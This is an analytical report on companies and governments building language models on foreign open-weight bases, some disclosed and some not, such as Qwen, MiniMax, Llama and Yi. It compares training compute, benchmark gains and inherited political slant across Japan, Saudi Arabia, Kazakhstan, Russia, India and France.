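In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information as well as news, launched a model called Thomson. In its press release, the company called Thomson its "first proprietary large language model, developed in-house" and described its base only as "a strong open-source foundation" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). In a longer post, it identified the base as Snowdon, a model from a laboratory the company had founded with Imperial College London (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Customers could not tell from either name that the weights came from China.

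Thomson Reuters did tell journalists at a media briefing that its most recent starting point was Qwen 3.5, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026). The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that Joel Hron, the chief technology officer, described Snowdon as a Qwen model that a joint team had spent several months adapting to remove political bias and make it safe. He also said the company was not necessarily tied to Qwen. That claim is credible because Thomson Reuters says it had already changed the underlying model many times, but each new base has to come from a developer that still releases its weights.

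Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* also includes the comparison missing from Rakuten's December table. It plots the scores of Qwen 3.5, Snowdon and Thomson in subjects such as law, tax and coding, so readers can see what the adaptation changed. The press release would have been better if it had named Qwen, but a customer who looked further could find out what the model was.

### Why companies keep quiet

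Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose a Chinese base model. *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a June survey in which 9 per cent of American respondents trusted Chinese models and 52 per cent trusted American ones. Committees of the US House of Representatives have sent letters to Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash asking about their use of Chinese AI. Executives told Capelouto that such letters were not stopping companies from using the models, though they might discourage some from disclosing it.

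The savings are large enough to explain why companies keep building on these models. Pinterest's chief executive said that open models, including a fine-tuned Qwen, cost the company less than 8 per cent of what comparable closed models would. Calling a model home-grown may also impress investors, or a ministry that wants a national AI industry.

Companies also stay silent about using American models, so silence is not a reliable sign of a Chinese base. Capelouto had dozens of conversations with companies' chatbots, and virtually all refused to name their underlying model. Kayak later said that its chatbot used OpenAI's technology, and Hilton said that its chatbot used Anthropic's Claude. Many companies probably just consider their choice of supplier private.

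Some companies have found that disclosure can help sell a product. Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, launched a chatbot in the same month as Rakuten AI 3.0 and named DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss as the bases of its three versions. Lautier reports in *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* that the original model refused 72 per cent of politically sensitive questions and that Sakana reduced this to almost zero. Sakana could not have advertised that improvement without naming the original model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Harvey, an American legal technology company, also announced that it had built its Tenet model on Kimi K3.

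### Ordinary engineering or a misleading label?

Developers publish weights so that others can build on them, and Moonshot was pleased that Cursor had. The adapted models were different products from their bases, and Composer 2 is just as useful to a programmer who learns that it was built on Kimi. Running downloaded weights also avoids one of the main worries about Chinese chatbots. Japanese officials had warned that DeepSeek's own service stores personal data in China, but Rakuten runs its model in an isolated cloud and says all data stays there.

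Amit Jain, who heads the AI company Luma AI, told Capelouto that full transparency would be impossible to implement. A chatbot may use a cheap model to sort requests and a better one to answer them, and the combination can change. This is a reasonable objection to labelling every answer, but a weak one for Rakuten AI 3.0 and Composer 2, because each had a single base model that the company had chosen months earlier or tested against named alternatives.

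Buyers have practical reasons to want to know which base model a product uses. The base may pass on political refusals or security weaknesses, and a customer who knows which model it is can look up what others have found in it. A customer bound by rules against Chinese-derived products needs to know the base to comply. Buyers also need the base's scores to judge whether a company's own training is worth paying for, particularly when the base is free.

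Cursor's omission misled people about who had done the pre-training, but the company corrected it within days and published the comparison with Kimi. Rakuten's omission is harder to defend. Although Rakuten acknowledged using open-source models, it took public money intended to strengthen Japan's AI development and promoted the result as Japan's largest model without naming the base model, which the public needed to know to judge what had been developed in Japan. GENIAC could prevent a repeat without banning reuse by requiring each recipient to name its base model and report how much the subsidised training improved it.

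## Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Kazakhstan: national models openly built on foreign weights

In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN, owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, announced humain-m3, an Arabic model. It said at launch that the model was derived from MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup MiniMax, whereas Rakuten had left its users to discover which model it had built on. Singapore and Kazakhstan have also adapted foreign models to languages that the big developers serve badly, though Kazakhstan has been less clear about the origin of its largest model.

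### What HUMAIN commissioned

MiniMax released M3 in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *MiniMax M3*, the company presented it as the first open-weight model to combine top-tier coding, inputs of up to a million tokens, and training on several kinds of media. MiniMax says the model has about 428 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active.

humain-m3 is the same size. HUMAIN (2026) states that the model had further pre-training on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic text, and describes it as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". This wording suggests that the Chinese company did most of the training. HUMAIN doesn't say who collected the Arabic text.

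A year earlier, HUMAIN had made a stronger claim about a smaller model, ALLAM 34B. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, called the chatbot based on it "built in Saudi Arabia by Saudi talent", according to Arabian Business's *Saudi’s HUMAIN launches Arabic-first AI model fluent in Islamic values and heritage*. More than 120 specialists worked on ALLAM and the chatbot, and more than 600 subject experts helped refine the model. HUMAIN gave no comparable account of Saudi work on humain-m3.

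HUMAIN says humain-m3 had the highest average score among the frontier models tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. Dou's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* gives the average as 89.37 per cent and reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. HUMAIN's account omits who ran the tests, and neither account includes a score for the original MiniMax-M3. Readers therefore can't tell whether the Arabic training produced the lead or M3 already had most of it. MiniMax could easily settle this by running the same seven tests on both models.

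The version that HUMAIN opened to researchers in September was also unfinished. The Saudi state company, which commissioned the model, planned to release the weights in October, after safety training. Other developers would receive them under the MiniMax Community License, named after the model's Chinese supplier.

### How much training a trillion tokens adds

The rule of six operations per active parameter and token gives a rough figure for the Arabic training:

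6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

As with Olmo 3, the size of this addition relative to the original pre-training depends only on the token counts. MiniMax does not appear to have published M3's, so the table uses the counts of other recent models as possible values.

| If MiniMax pre-trained M3 on | The Arabic training added |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 10% |
| 15.5 trillion, as for Kimi K2 | 6.5% |
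| 19.7 trillion, as for Solar Open 100B | 5.1% |
| 33 trillion, as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.0% |

HUMAIN says "more than" a trillion, so each percentage is a minimum. The true figure is probably still below 10 per cent, because large Chinese models are now rarely trained on fewer than about 10 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning and other post-training would be additional for both models.

The chip time was probably cheap. At the speed DeepSeek reached in training V3, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, the Arabic run would take about 115,000 chip-hours, or $230,000 at $2 an hour. This leaves out experiments, staff, data and any fee MiniMax charged. A trillion tokens of good Arabic text may well have been harder to get than the chips.

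A small share of the computing can still greatly change the model's Arabic. If M3 had been trained on 20 trillion tokens and 1 per cent of them were Arabic, its training would have included 200 billion Arabic tokens. The extra trillion would raise that to 1.2 trillion, six times as many.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore had similar reasons to adapt a model. Its digital minister said that Western models trained mainly on English "will perhaps not meet the requirements" of Singapore and its neighbours, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues. South-East Asia has hundreds of languages, and many have too little text online to attract a commercial developer.

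The national programme AI Singapore makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia. ISSAI (2026), the institute that built Kazakhstan's first national model, puts Singapore's commitment to the project at about $52 million and notes that the version released in December 2024 was built on Meta's Llama family. AI Singapore later switched to Alibaba's Qwen.

A developer that switches to a new base model has to repeat the regional training, because adjustments made to Llama's weights do not work in a different network. It can still reuse its text collection, its test questions and its staff's experience of adapting a model. If the chip time costs no more than it probably did for humain-m3, a $52 million programme can afford to switch whenever a better base appears.

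### Kazakhstan's first model and its larger successor

ISSAI, part of Nazarbayev University, released KazLLM in December 2024 in 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. It chose to build on Llama 3.1 as one of the strongest open designs at the time, and points out that Kazakhstan has little private research funding for building a model from scratch. ISSAI says a university foundation, the technology park Astana Hub and the telecoms firm QazCode funded the work without taxpayers' money.

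ISSAI writes that it used Llama's architecture, which leaves open whether it also used the weights. It almost certainly did, because it trained on so little data. Astana Hub gave the dataset as 148 billion tokens, about two for each parameter of the larger model, whereas the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had more than 170 per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model that started from random weights would have learned far too little from so few tokens. ISSAI's hardware is further evidence. At DeepSeek's speed, its eight Nvidia DGX H100 machines, with 64 chips in total, could process 148 billion tokens once in about five weeks but would have needed nearly ten years for 15 trillion.

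The origin of AlemLLM, the successor that Astana Hub released in August 2025, is harder to establish. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 247 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Astana Hub says on the model's page that it "customized" AlemLLM to give more helpful answers in Kazakh, with technical support from 01.AI, Kai-Fu Lee's company in Beijing. "Customized" implies that there was an existing model, but the page doesn't name one. Kazakhstan's national AI platform, run by NITEC, lists the architecture of KazLLM and a smaller model called Sherkala as Llama 3.1, but lists AlemLLM's only as "MoE".

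The most likely candidate is a model from 01.AI. El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025) reports that AlemLLM was created "on the YuAI Lightning platform" during a visit by Lee. "YuAI Lightning" is probably a garbled reference to Yi-Lightning, which 01.AI released in 2024. 01.AI's *Company Overview* says the company launched AlemLLM jointly with Kazakhstan, but it lists Yi-Lightning at 100 billion parameters, far fewer than AlemLLM's 247 billion. The 100 billion figure may be only a rough size class, since 01.AI gives the same one for Yi-Large. Comparing AlemLLM's weights with Yi-Lightning's could settle the question if 01.AI supplied the latter.

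DeepSeek's role is even more doubtful. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) credits both companies with building the national model. Astana Hub mentions DeepSeek only in its table of competitors' scores, and AlemLLM cannot simply be a fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, because that model is a different size, at 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek could have contributed methods, or its models could have generated training answers, but the public evidence doesn't establish either.

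Astana Hub's scores at least show how much each model gained over its known or suspected base. Each score averages the same six tests in three languages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Kazakh | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.841 |
| KazLLM 70B | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.855 |
| Yi-Lightning | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.909 |
| AlemLLM | 0.826 | 0.848 | 0.921 |
| GPT-4o | 0.776 | 0.808 | 0.862 |

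KazLLM improved on Llama by 0.127 in Kazakh and hardly changed in Russian and English, as one would expect after training aimed at Kazakh. AlemLLM scored higher than Yi-Lightning by 0.014 in Kazakh and Russian and by 0.012 in English. If Yi-Lightning was the base, customisation improved all three languages slightly, with almost no extra gain in Kazakh. If it wasn't, the comparison is little help in judging what Astana Hub added. Either way, 01.AI's Yi-Lightning already scored higher than KazLLM in Kazakh, although it wasn't a Kazakh national project.

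Local developers have done more visible work on applications. Kazpravda reported in February 2026 that they were building 42 products on AlemLLM, including a legal adviser and an assistant for procurement and tax rules. KazLLM had handled 138,000 requests and AlemLLM more than 480,000, most of them from private companies. Both totals are small for a country of 20 million people. Qazinform's *KazLLM与AlemLLM* reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that month that the public still did not trust KazLLM enough, and that officials refused to disclose what the projects cost.

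### What continued pre-training changes

Continued pre-training adjusts a model's weights only where they predict the new text badly. A model trained on a trillion tokens of Arabic learns spelling, grammar and idiom, the facts that Arabic writers mention often, and their usual phrasing. It gets little correction on subjects that the new text seldom covers. Developers normally mix in some of the older kinds of text, because a model trained on one language alone starts to lose earlier skills.

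KazLLM's results on the individual Kazakh tests fit this description. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 0.79 against Llama's 0.52. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, it scored 0.77 against 0.78. Llama could evidently already solve these problems in Kazakh, and more Kazakh text did not improve its arithmetic. Astana Hub used a version of Llama with Meta's own post-training, which may account for part of the difference.

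Local knowledge is harder to add to a model than fluency. Qazinform's *AI trained in Kazakh language and culture to help preserve historical heritage* (2026) describes a new 500-question test on Kazakhstan's history and traditions, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored about 36 per cent. A national model could do better, but only if somebody has written down the missing facts and the developer includes them in the training text. A model can easily fail to learn facts that appear in only a few documents among a hundred billion other tokens, so the developer may have to repeat them or let the chatbot look them up.

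### What persists from the base

A chatbot's political slant can come from its pre-training text, from post-training that rewards some answers and refusals over others, or from filters the company adds outside the model. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that a filter affects only the provider's service, whereas a restriction in the weights is carried into every copy and every fine-tuned version.

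Colville and colleagues found this difference when they asked two versions of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking the same questions. The downloadable model, which had no internet access, repeated Chinese government positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The chatbot on Moonshot's website searched foreign sources and gave balanced answers to some of the questions. It began to answer others but then replaced its answers with refusals, apparently because of a filter. A government that runs the weights on its own machines avoids the filter but keeps what the model learned in training. In this case it would also lose the searches that had made some answers more balanced.

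Colville and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on derivatives. They tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese bases, and found none completely free of what Chinese officials call information guidance. One was a Japanese model that Abeja had built on Qwen2.5 with government grants. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it answered in Chinese. In one of three attempts, its response described it as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Its answers about the Senkaku islands acknowledged Japan's hold on them when the testers used only the Japanese name, but claimed they had been Chinese since ancient times when the testers added the Chinese name.

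The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker than it sounds because one guided answer was enough to count against a company, and the testers asked each question only three times and judged the answers by reading them. It shows that adaptation often leaves some slant behind, but the testers didn't measure how much slant a given amount of new training removes.

Sakana AI says it has almost eliminated political refusals from its DeepSeek-based model, which suggests that developers can remove much of the original model's censorship. But refusals are the easiest symptom to count, and a model that no longer refuses may still give one-sided answers. Colville and colleagues report such answers from versions of DeepSeek's model that developers had modified to remove the censorship.

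Other work confirms that part of the problem lies in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 appears in several languages and passes to models trained on R1's answers. Because this is distillation, it doesn't show how much of the censorship survives training on a trillion tokens of new text. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that in a test by the security company CrowdStrike, R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. For the same programming task, mentioning that the code was for use in Tibet made severe flaws up to 50 per cent more likely. A ministry that tested its chatbot only with political questions would miss such an effect.

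humain-m3 came out after the tests by Colville and colleagues, so its slant remains unmeasured there. A trillion Arabic tokens is a lot of new text, and it may well have changed the model's answers in Arabic more than its answers in English. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3 defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang when they asked in English, yet cited Amnesty International's criticism in Thai and Hindi. HUMAIN would therefore have to test both languages, preferably with the same questions for M3, to learn what its training had changed.

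### Does such a model give a country control?

In November 2026 Amin called HUMAIN "completely independent, resilient and sovereign", according to Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*. He announced that an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters would be available in the kingdom in December. He credited Saudis with the software, the cloud service and the operation of the data centres, but did not say who had trained the model.

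Amin had used similar words in August 2025, when HUMAIN put two open-weight OpenAI models on machines from the American company Groq in its Saudi data centres. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI’s latest open-source models on Groq platform inside Saudi Arabia* reports that he promised local developers "frontier AI with full sovereignty". By sovereignty he evidently meant control over where a model runs and who sees the data.

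Kazakhstan runs AlemLLM on a state supercomputer with no internet connection, so officials can use it without sending documents abroad. A foreign company cannot switch it off or raise its price. The government can also change what the model says, though such changes do not always benefit citizens. Colville and colleagues mention cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or to promote a narrower definition of those rights.

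*Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who says that HUMAIN gets infrastructure it can control and upgrade, and that open models let latecomers build sovereign ones at a manageable cost. He is right about the cost. Having the weights also lets HUMAIN adjust humain-m3 by itself, but an improvement as large as the one from M3's predecessor to M3 would probably require a new base model, and so far MiniMax makes those.

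Kazpravda says that developers usually update such models two to four times a year. A downloaded model still works after its supplier has withdrawn, but at that pace it soon becomes outdated. The supplier may also change the terms. NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026) lists M3 under a non-commercial licence, so a company would need its own agreement to build a paid service on it. Alibaba has already kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed.

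The usual defence of building on foreign weights is that a country can change suppliers. All three have used more than one: Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has hosted American models and commissioned a Chinese one, Singapore went from Llama to Qwen, and Kazakhstan went from Llama to a model made with 01.AI. The extra training costs little compared with the base model, so no single company has much power over them. But switching works only as long as several companies keep giving away models close to their best. If the leading developers all stopped at about the same time, because of export rules or a need for revenue, being able to switch would not help.

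The United Arab Emirates depends less on foreign weights because it has its own base models. Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents* reports that the six Jais 3 language models of October 2026, the largest with 375 billion parameters, all build on K2 Horizon, a fully open model family that an Abu Dhabi university institute released a month earlier. The developers say the largest Jais 3 model matches the strongest open models in understanding Arabic, and they are publishing the 24 benchmarks they used. If foreign labs stopped releasing weights, the institute would still have the data, code and people that produced K2 Horizon.

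Few countries can pay for that, but they can choose who adapts the foreign model. KazLLM is the weaker of Kazakhstan's two large models, but a local institute trained it and learned how to do so. Kazakhstan relied on 01.AI for AlemLLM, and in June 2026 it set up a joint venture with the company, Q.AI, to develop its national AI capability. A former Kazakh vice minister runs Q.AI. If the venture's Kazakh engineers prepare the data and do the training, the country could switch to another base model when 01.AI has nothing better to offer. If 01.AI delivers finished models, as MiniMax did for HUMAIN, Kazakhstan will depend on a foreign company even for the adaptation, which it could afford to do itself.

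## Russia, India and France: training from scratch or starting from another model

Russia's two main chatbot developers are Sber, the country's largest bank, and Yandex, which runs its main search engine. Sber trained its recent GigaChat models from scratch, using a design much like DeepSeek's, while Yandex reportedly started at least one of its larger models from Alibaba's Qwen. India's Sarvam has tried both approaches. France's Mistral has trained its own models since three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023.

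### GigaChat's DeepSeek-like design

Sber released the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview in November 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch, according to Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025). Sber has described the design as inspired by DeepSeek-V3. The model has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion for each token, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion and 37 billion. Sber's documentation for the next version, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, lists three parts that DeepSeek-V3 also has: a mixture of experts, multi-head latent attention, and training to predict several tokens at once. It also refers users to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's guides for advice on running a model of this size.

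Sber still had to do a full pre-training run. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a software listing, puts the training text at 14 trillion tokens. If that is right, pre-training took about

6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations,

or 92 per cent as many as DeepSeek-V3. Sber also used about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text. It does not name the models that wrote them.

GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was on Hugging Face by mid-July 2026, as ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* shows. It is smaller, with 432 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active. It combines latent attention with layers that use the gated delta rule, much as Moonshot's Kimi K3 does. Sber reports in *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* that the model needs about a quarter as much key-value cache per token as its predecessor.

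Sber also published checkpoints from the training of version 3.5, which anyone can download. If the set includes early ones, outsiders can check Sber's claim more thoroughly than Upstage's visitors could in an afternoon. An earlier paper, *GigaChat Family* (2025), names the people who prepared the pre-training data, ran the training and built the tokeniser. This fits Sber's account but is much weaker evidence than the checkpoints.

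Sber ran the published comparisons itself. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra averages 0.676 in them, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 averages 0.648. But the table has no DeepSeek score for one of the 12 tests. On the 11 tests with scores for both models, GigaChat averages 0.666, and most of its remaining lead comes from a single mathematics test. Without that test, GigaChat averages 0.703 and DeepSeek 0.699.

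The base model of Sber's GigaChat 3.5 outscored DeepSeek V3.2's base model, averaging 78.1 to 75.1 in mathematics and 71.9 to 65.6 in coding. After post-training, the two were nearly level across 15 tests, with GigaChat at 60.1 and DeepSeek at 61.0, but GigaChat scored 13.5 to DeepSeek's 29.2 on tasks in a computer terminal. Sber seems to have caught up with V3.2 in pre-training but not yet in teaching a model to carry out long tasks. DeepSeek had already released V4-Pro, which Sber left out of its tables.

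### Yandex and the Qwen weights

On 17 July 2026 Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, told the upper house of the Russian parliament that Sber had the only fully Russian model left and that Yandex was training Qwen further. Yandex called this untrue and said it kept "the full development cycle" and did not depend on outside solutions, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» ответил на слова Грефа о зависимости компании от китайского ИИ* (2026).

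Gref had a point about at least one model. iPhones.ru's *Герман Греф заявил, что Яндекс дообучает (китайский) Qwen, и это не радует*, citing Kommersant, reports that Yandex started YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B-base, then ran its own full cycle of training on Russian and other data. Starting from Qwen made some experiments up to 20 times faster. Yandex's denial doesn't contradict this, because a company can carry out every stage of training itself and still start from someone else's weights.

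Yandex could also pre-train models. Featherless' *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain* (2025) reports that the small model of the same generation was trained on 15 trillion tokens, enough for a full pre-training run. With 8 billion parameters, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same text would have taken four times as many, which may explain why Yandex started the larger one from another model's weights.

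In October 2025 Yandex launched an assistant called Alice AI (Yandex's *Alice, what's new?* (2025)). LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, an unofficial catalogue, states that the underlying model, Alice AI LLM, also started from open-source weights, but does not name them. Yandex later disclosed that this model had three times the total parameters and seven times the active parameters of a newer one, or roughly 240 billion total and 21 billion active. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B is almost exactly that size. The match suggests that Alice AI LLM may have started from Qwen's weights but does not prove it, and outsiders cannot compare the two sets of weights because Yandex keeps its own private.

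Two months after Gref's speech, Yandex released two models that it said it had trained from scratch. The first was for its search engine (CNews, *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain*, 2026). The second, Alice AI Foundation LLM, has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Yandex did not start from anyone else's weights. Yandex trained the model on 18 trillion tokens, according to *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (Vedomosti, 2026).

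A Sber representative told Vedomosti that many compact models with up to 100 billion parameters already existed and that a country's standing depended on much larger ones. Mikhail Koroteev of Russia's Financial University thought Yandex was responding to the argument about its origins and trying to catch up with Sber.

The Foundation model shows what a developer can gain by choosing its own training text. Yandex reports that on questions about facts that interest Russian users, it beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash's base model, which has more than four times as many active parameters. It had no clear advantage on olympiad mathematics, where Yandex reports that it shares first place with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which also has about 3 billion active parameters. Yandex wrote the two Russian fact tests, but others can repeat the comparison because it published them with reference answers and the full procedure,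 according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (2026).

### How scarce chips affected the choice

Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) reports that sanctions complicated the supply of suitable servers to Russia in 2024. Running the servers was also risky because, without the manufacturer's support, a company might have to replace a whole machine after a breakdown. Companies therefore had to buy spares or accept losing part of their capacity.

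Gref estimates that Russian models are about six months behind Chinese ones, and blames a lack of computing capacity. He claims Chinese companies face practically no limits on computing capacity, but this overlooks American export controls. He also argues that whoever can run many experiments in parallel will win, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). Yandex's AI development director, Alexander Krainov, agreed that conditions were difficult (BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США*).

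If the main constraint is running experiments, starting from Qwen's weights was sensible. An engineer can compare two collections of Russian text by briefly training an already capable model on each, instead of first teaching a random network to write. However, Sber worked under the same sanctions and still trained a model that required almost as much computation as DeepSeek-V3. Scarcity therefore made borrowing more attractive but not necessary, at least for a bank with enough money.

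Politics, however, discouraged Russian companies from building on foreign models. Alexander Vedyakhin of Russia's AI Alliance, an industry group, wants Russian developers to have large domestic models "without having to rely on foreign alternatives" (AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026)). A law that took effect on 1 September created an official category of sovereign model, which gives companies another reason to avoid foreign weights.

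Yandex saved chip time when selecting its training documents. Running a computationally demanding model over the whole collection would have taken more than 200,000 chip-hours, so its engineers first filtered the documents with lightweight classifiers and ran the demanding model only on those that passed. This took tens of times less computing and kept about 95 per cent of the useful documents.

### Sarvam's move from Mistral's weights to its own

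Sarvam AI, a startup that makes models for Indian languages, based Sarvam-M on Mistral Small, an open-weight model with about 24 billion parameters. At a summit in India in February 2026, it launched two newer models that it said it had trained from scratch. Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Pratyush Kumar: "Everything that Sarvam has built is from scratch, with no data dependency."

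The first half of that claim is plausible. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports 16 trillion training tokens for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger. These are normal amounts for a full pre-training run and far more than adapting an existing model requires. "No data dependency" goes too far, because Sarvam also says it took fine-tuning prompts from open datasets, although it produced the answers itself.

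Like Sber, Sarvam stopped using another company's weights but continued to use other companies' methods. Sarvam says it developed the architecture in-house, and it did make its own choices, but the larger model uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, and both models balance their experts by adjusting the router's scores, as DeepSeek-V3 does. The reinforcement learning is a modified form of DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation.

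The Indian government paid for much of this by supplying computing power through its IndiaAI Mission. The data centre operator Yotta provided infrastructure and Nvidia gave technical support, according to *Sarvam new AI models launch*. The two pre-training runs together took about 9.5 × 10²³ operations by the six-operations rule. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, they would take about 800,000 chip-hours and cost $1.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding experiments.

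Sarvam says it built everything itself to have control over the data and training, and calls that control "a core requirement for a sovereign stack". It also designed its tokeniser for 22 Indian languages in 12 scripts so that the model needs fewer steps to write an answer, as Upstage did for Korean. Sarvam reports that its tokeniser and faster software together let the 30B model write Indian languages up to ten times as fast as a comparable Qwen model. Rakuten enlarged Mistral's vocabulary for a similar reason, so a company can get part of this benefit without training from scratch.

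Sarvam's own tests and independent ones give very different pictures of the models. In Sarvam's table, the 105B model beats the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air, which is almost the same size, on 13 of 14 benchmarks. In Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), GLM-4.5-Air is ahead:

| Model | Intelligence Index, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sarvam-M, built on Mistral Small | 8 |
| Sarvam 30B | 12 |
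| Sarvam 105B | 18 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 33 |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Five of Sarvam's 14 tests are in mathematics, where its model does well. Artificial Analysis also tested difficult work in a computer terminal, where Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5 per cent. On another test, which penalises wrong answers, both Sarvam models lost points because they guessed instead of declining to answer. But Sarvam 105B did better than GLM-4.5-Air on the agentic part of the index.

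Sarvam's report also mistakenly gives the 30B model two different scores on the AIME mathematics competition, 80.0 in the table and 88.3 in the text. The larger model scored 88.3, so someone probably copied that number into the wrong paragraph.

The general index is a poor guide to Sarvam's main market. Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, in both native and Latin script, and had Google's Gemini 3 choose between its models' answers and those of competitors. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of comparisons on average. Sarvam designed the test and a language model judged it, but the margin is large and the company published the prompts. Running the same test on an adapted version of gpt-oss-120B or GLM-4.5-Air would give a better measure of what Sarvam gained by training from scratch.

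### Mistral: borrowing through people and papers

Mistral's founders had worked on earlier language models. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had co-written Meta's paper on the first Llama models. Arthur Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind on Chinchilla, a study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, within months of its founding, and added a ChatGPT-style assistant, Le Chat, in February 2024.

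Much of what the three founders knew had been published, so other companies could read it too. Any advantage they had came from unpublished experience, such as knowing which experiments had failed. An employer can't take that experience back when a researcher leaves.

It is hard to measure how much this helped Mistral. The company moved fast, but it also raised more than €100 million in its first months, and a team without that money could not have paid for the same computing. Motif, the small Korean startup, built a strong model with fewer than 30 people, which suggests that a small team's skills matter a great deal but does not show that the team must come from a famous laboratory.

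Mistral's largest model may also have borrowed from DeepSeek's papers. *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) describes Mistral Large 3 as a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. Both figures are close to DeepSeek-V3's. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* calls the model a "granular" mixture of experts, meaning it has many small experts, as DeepSeek's models do. Mistral's announcement does not mention DeepSeek or describe the attention layers, so without comparing the configuration files, the similar size is weak evidence of borrowing at most.

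Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips but doesn't say how many tokens it used. If it used 15 trillion, training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken 3,000 chips about six weeks at the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved. Mistral published the base model's weights, so researchers could also test the claim that it was trained from scratch by comparing them with DeepSeek-V3's.

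On LMArena, where users choose between answers from unnamed models, Mistral Large 3 debuted sixth among open models and second among those that do not reason at length. That was a good result for a European company in December 2025, although users' preferences on short questions are weak evidence of how well a model handles difficult work.

Mistral has a commercial reason to train its own base models, because it sells companies custom versions of them. Three competing models, Upstage's Solar Pro 2, Rakuten AI 7B and Sarvam-M, started from Mistral's weights. Upstage and Sarvam later trained their own models.

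### What each route cost and gained

The table shows the computing used to pre-train models that their developers say they trained from scratch. It also includes YandexGPT 5 Lite, whose token count suggests a full training run. The calculations assume the speed DeepSeek reached with V3 and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Chip cost |
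|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | 36 billion | 14 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | $5.0 million |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | $1.2 million |
| Sarvam 105B | about 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | $1.2 million |
| Alice AI Foundation LLM | 3 billion | 18 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | $0.5 million |
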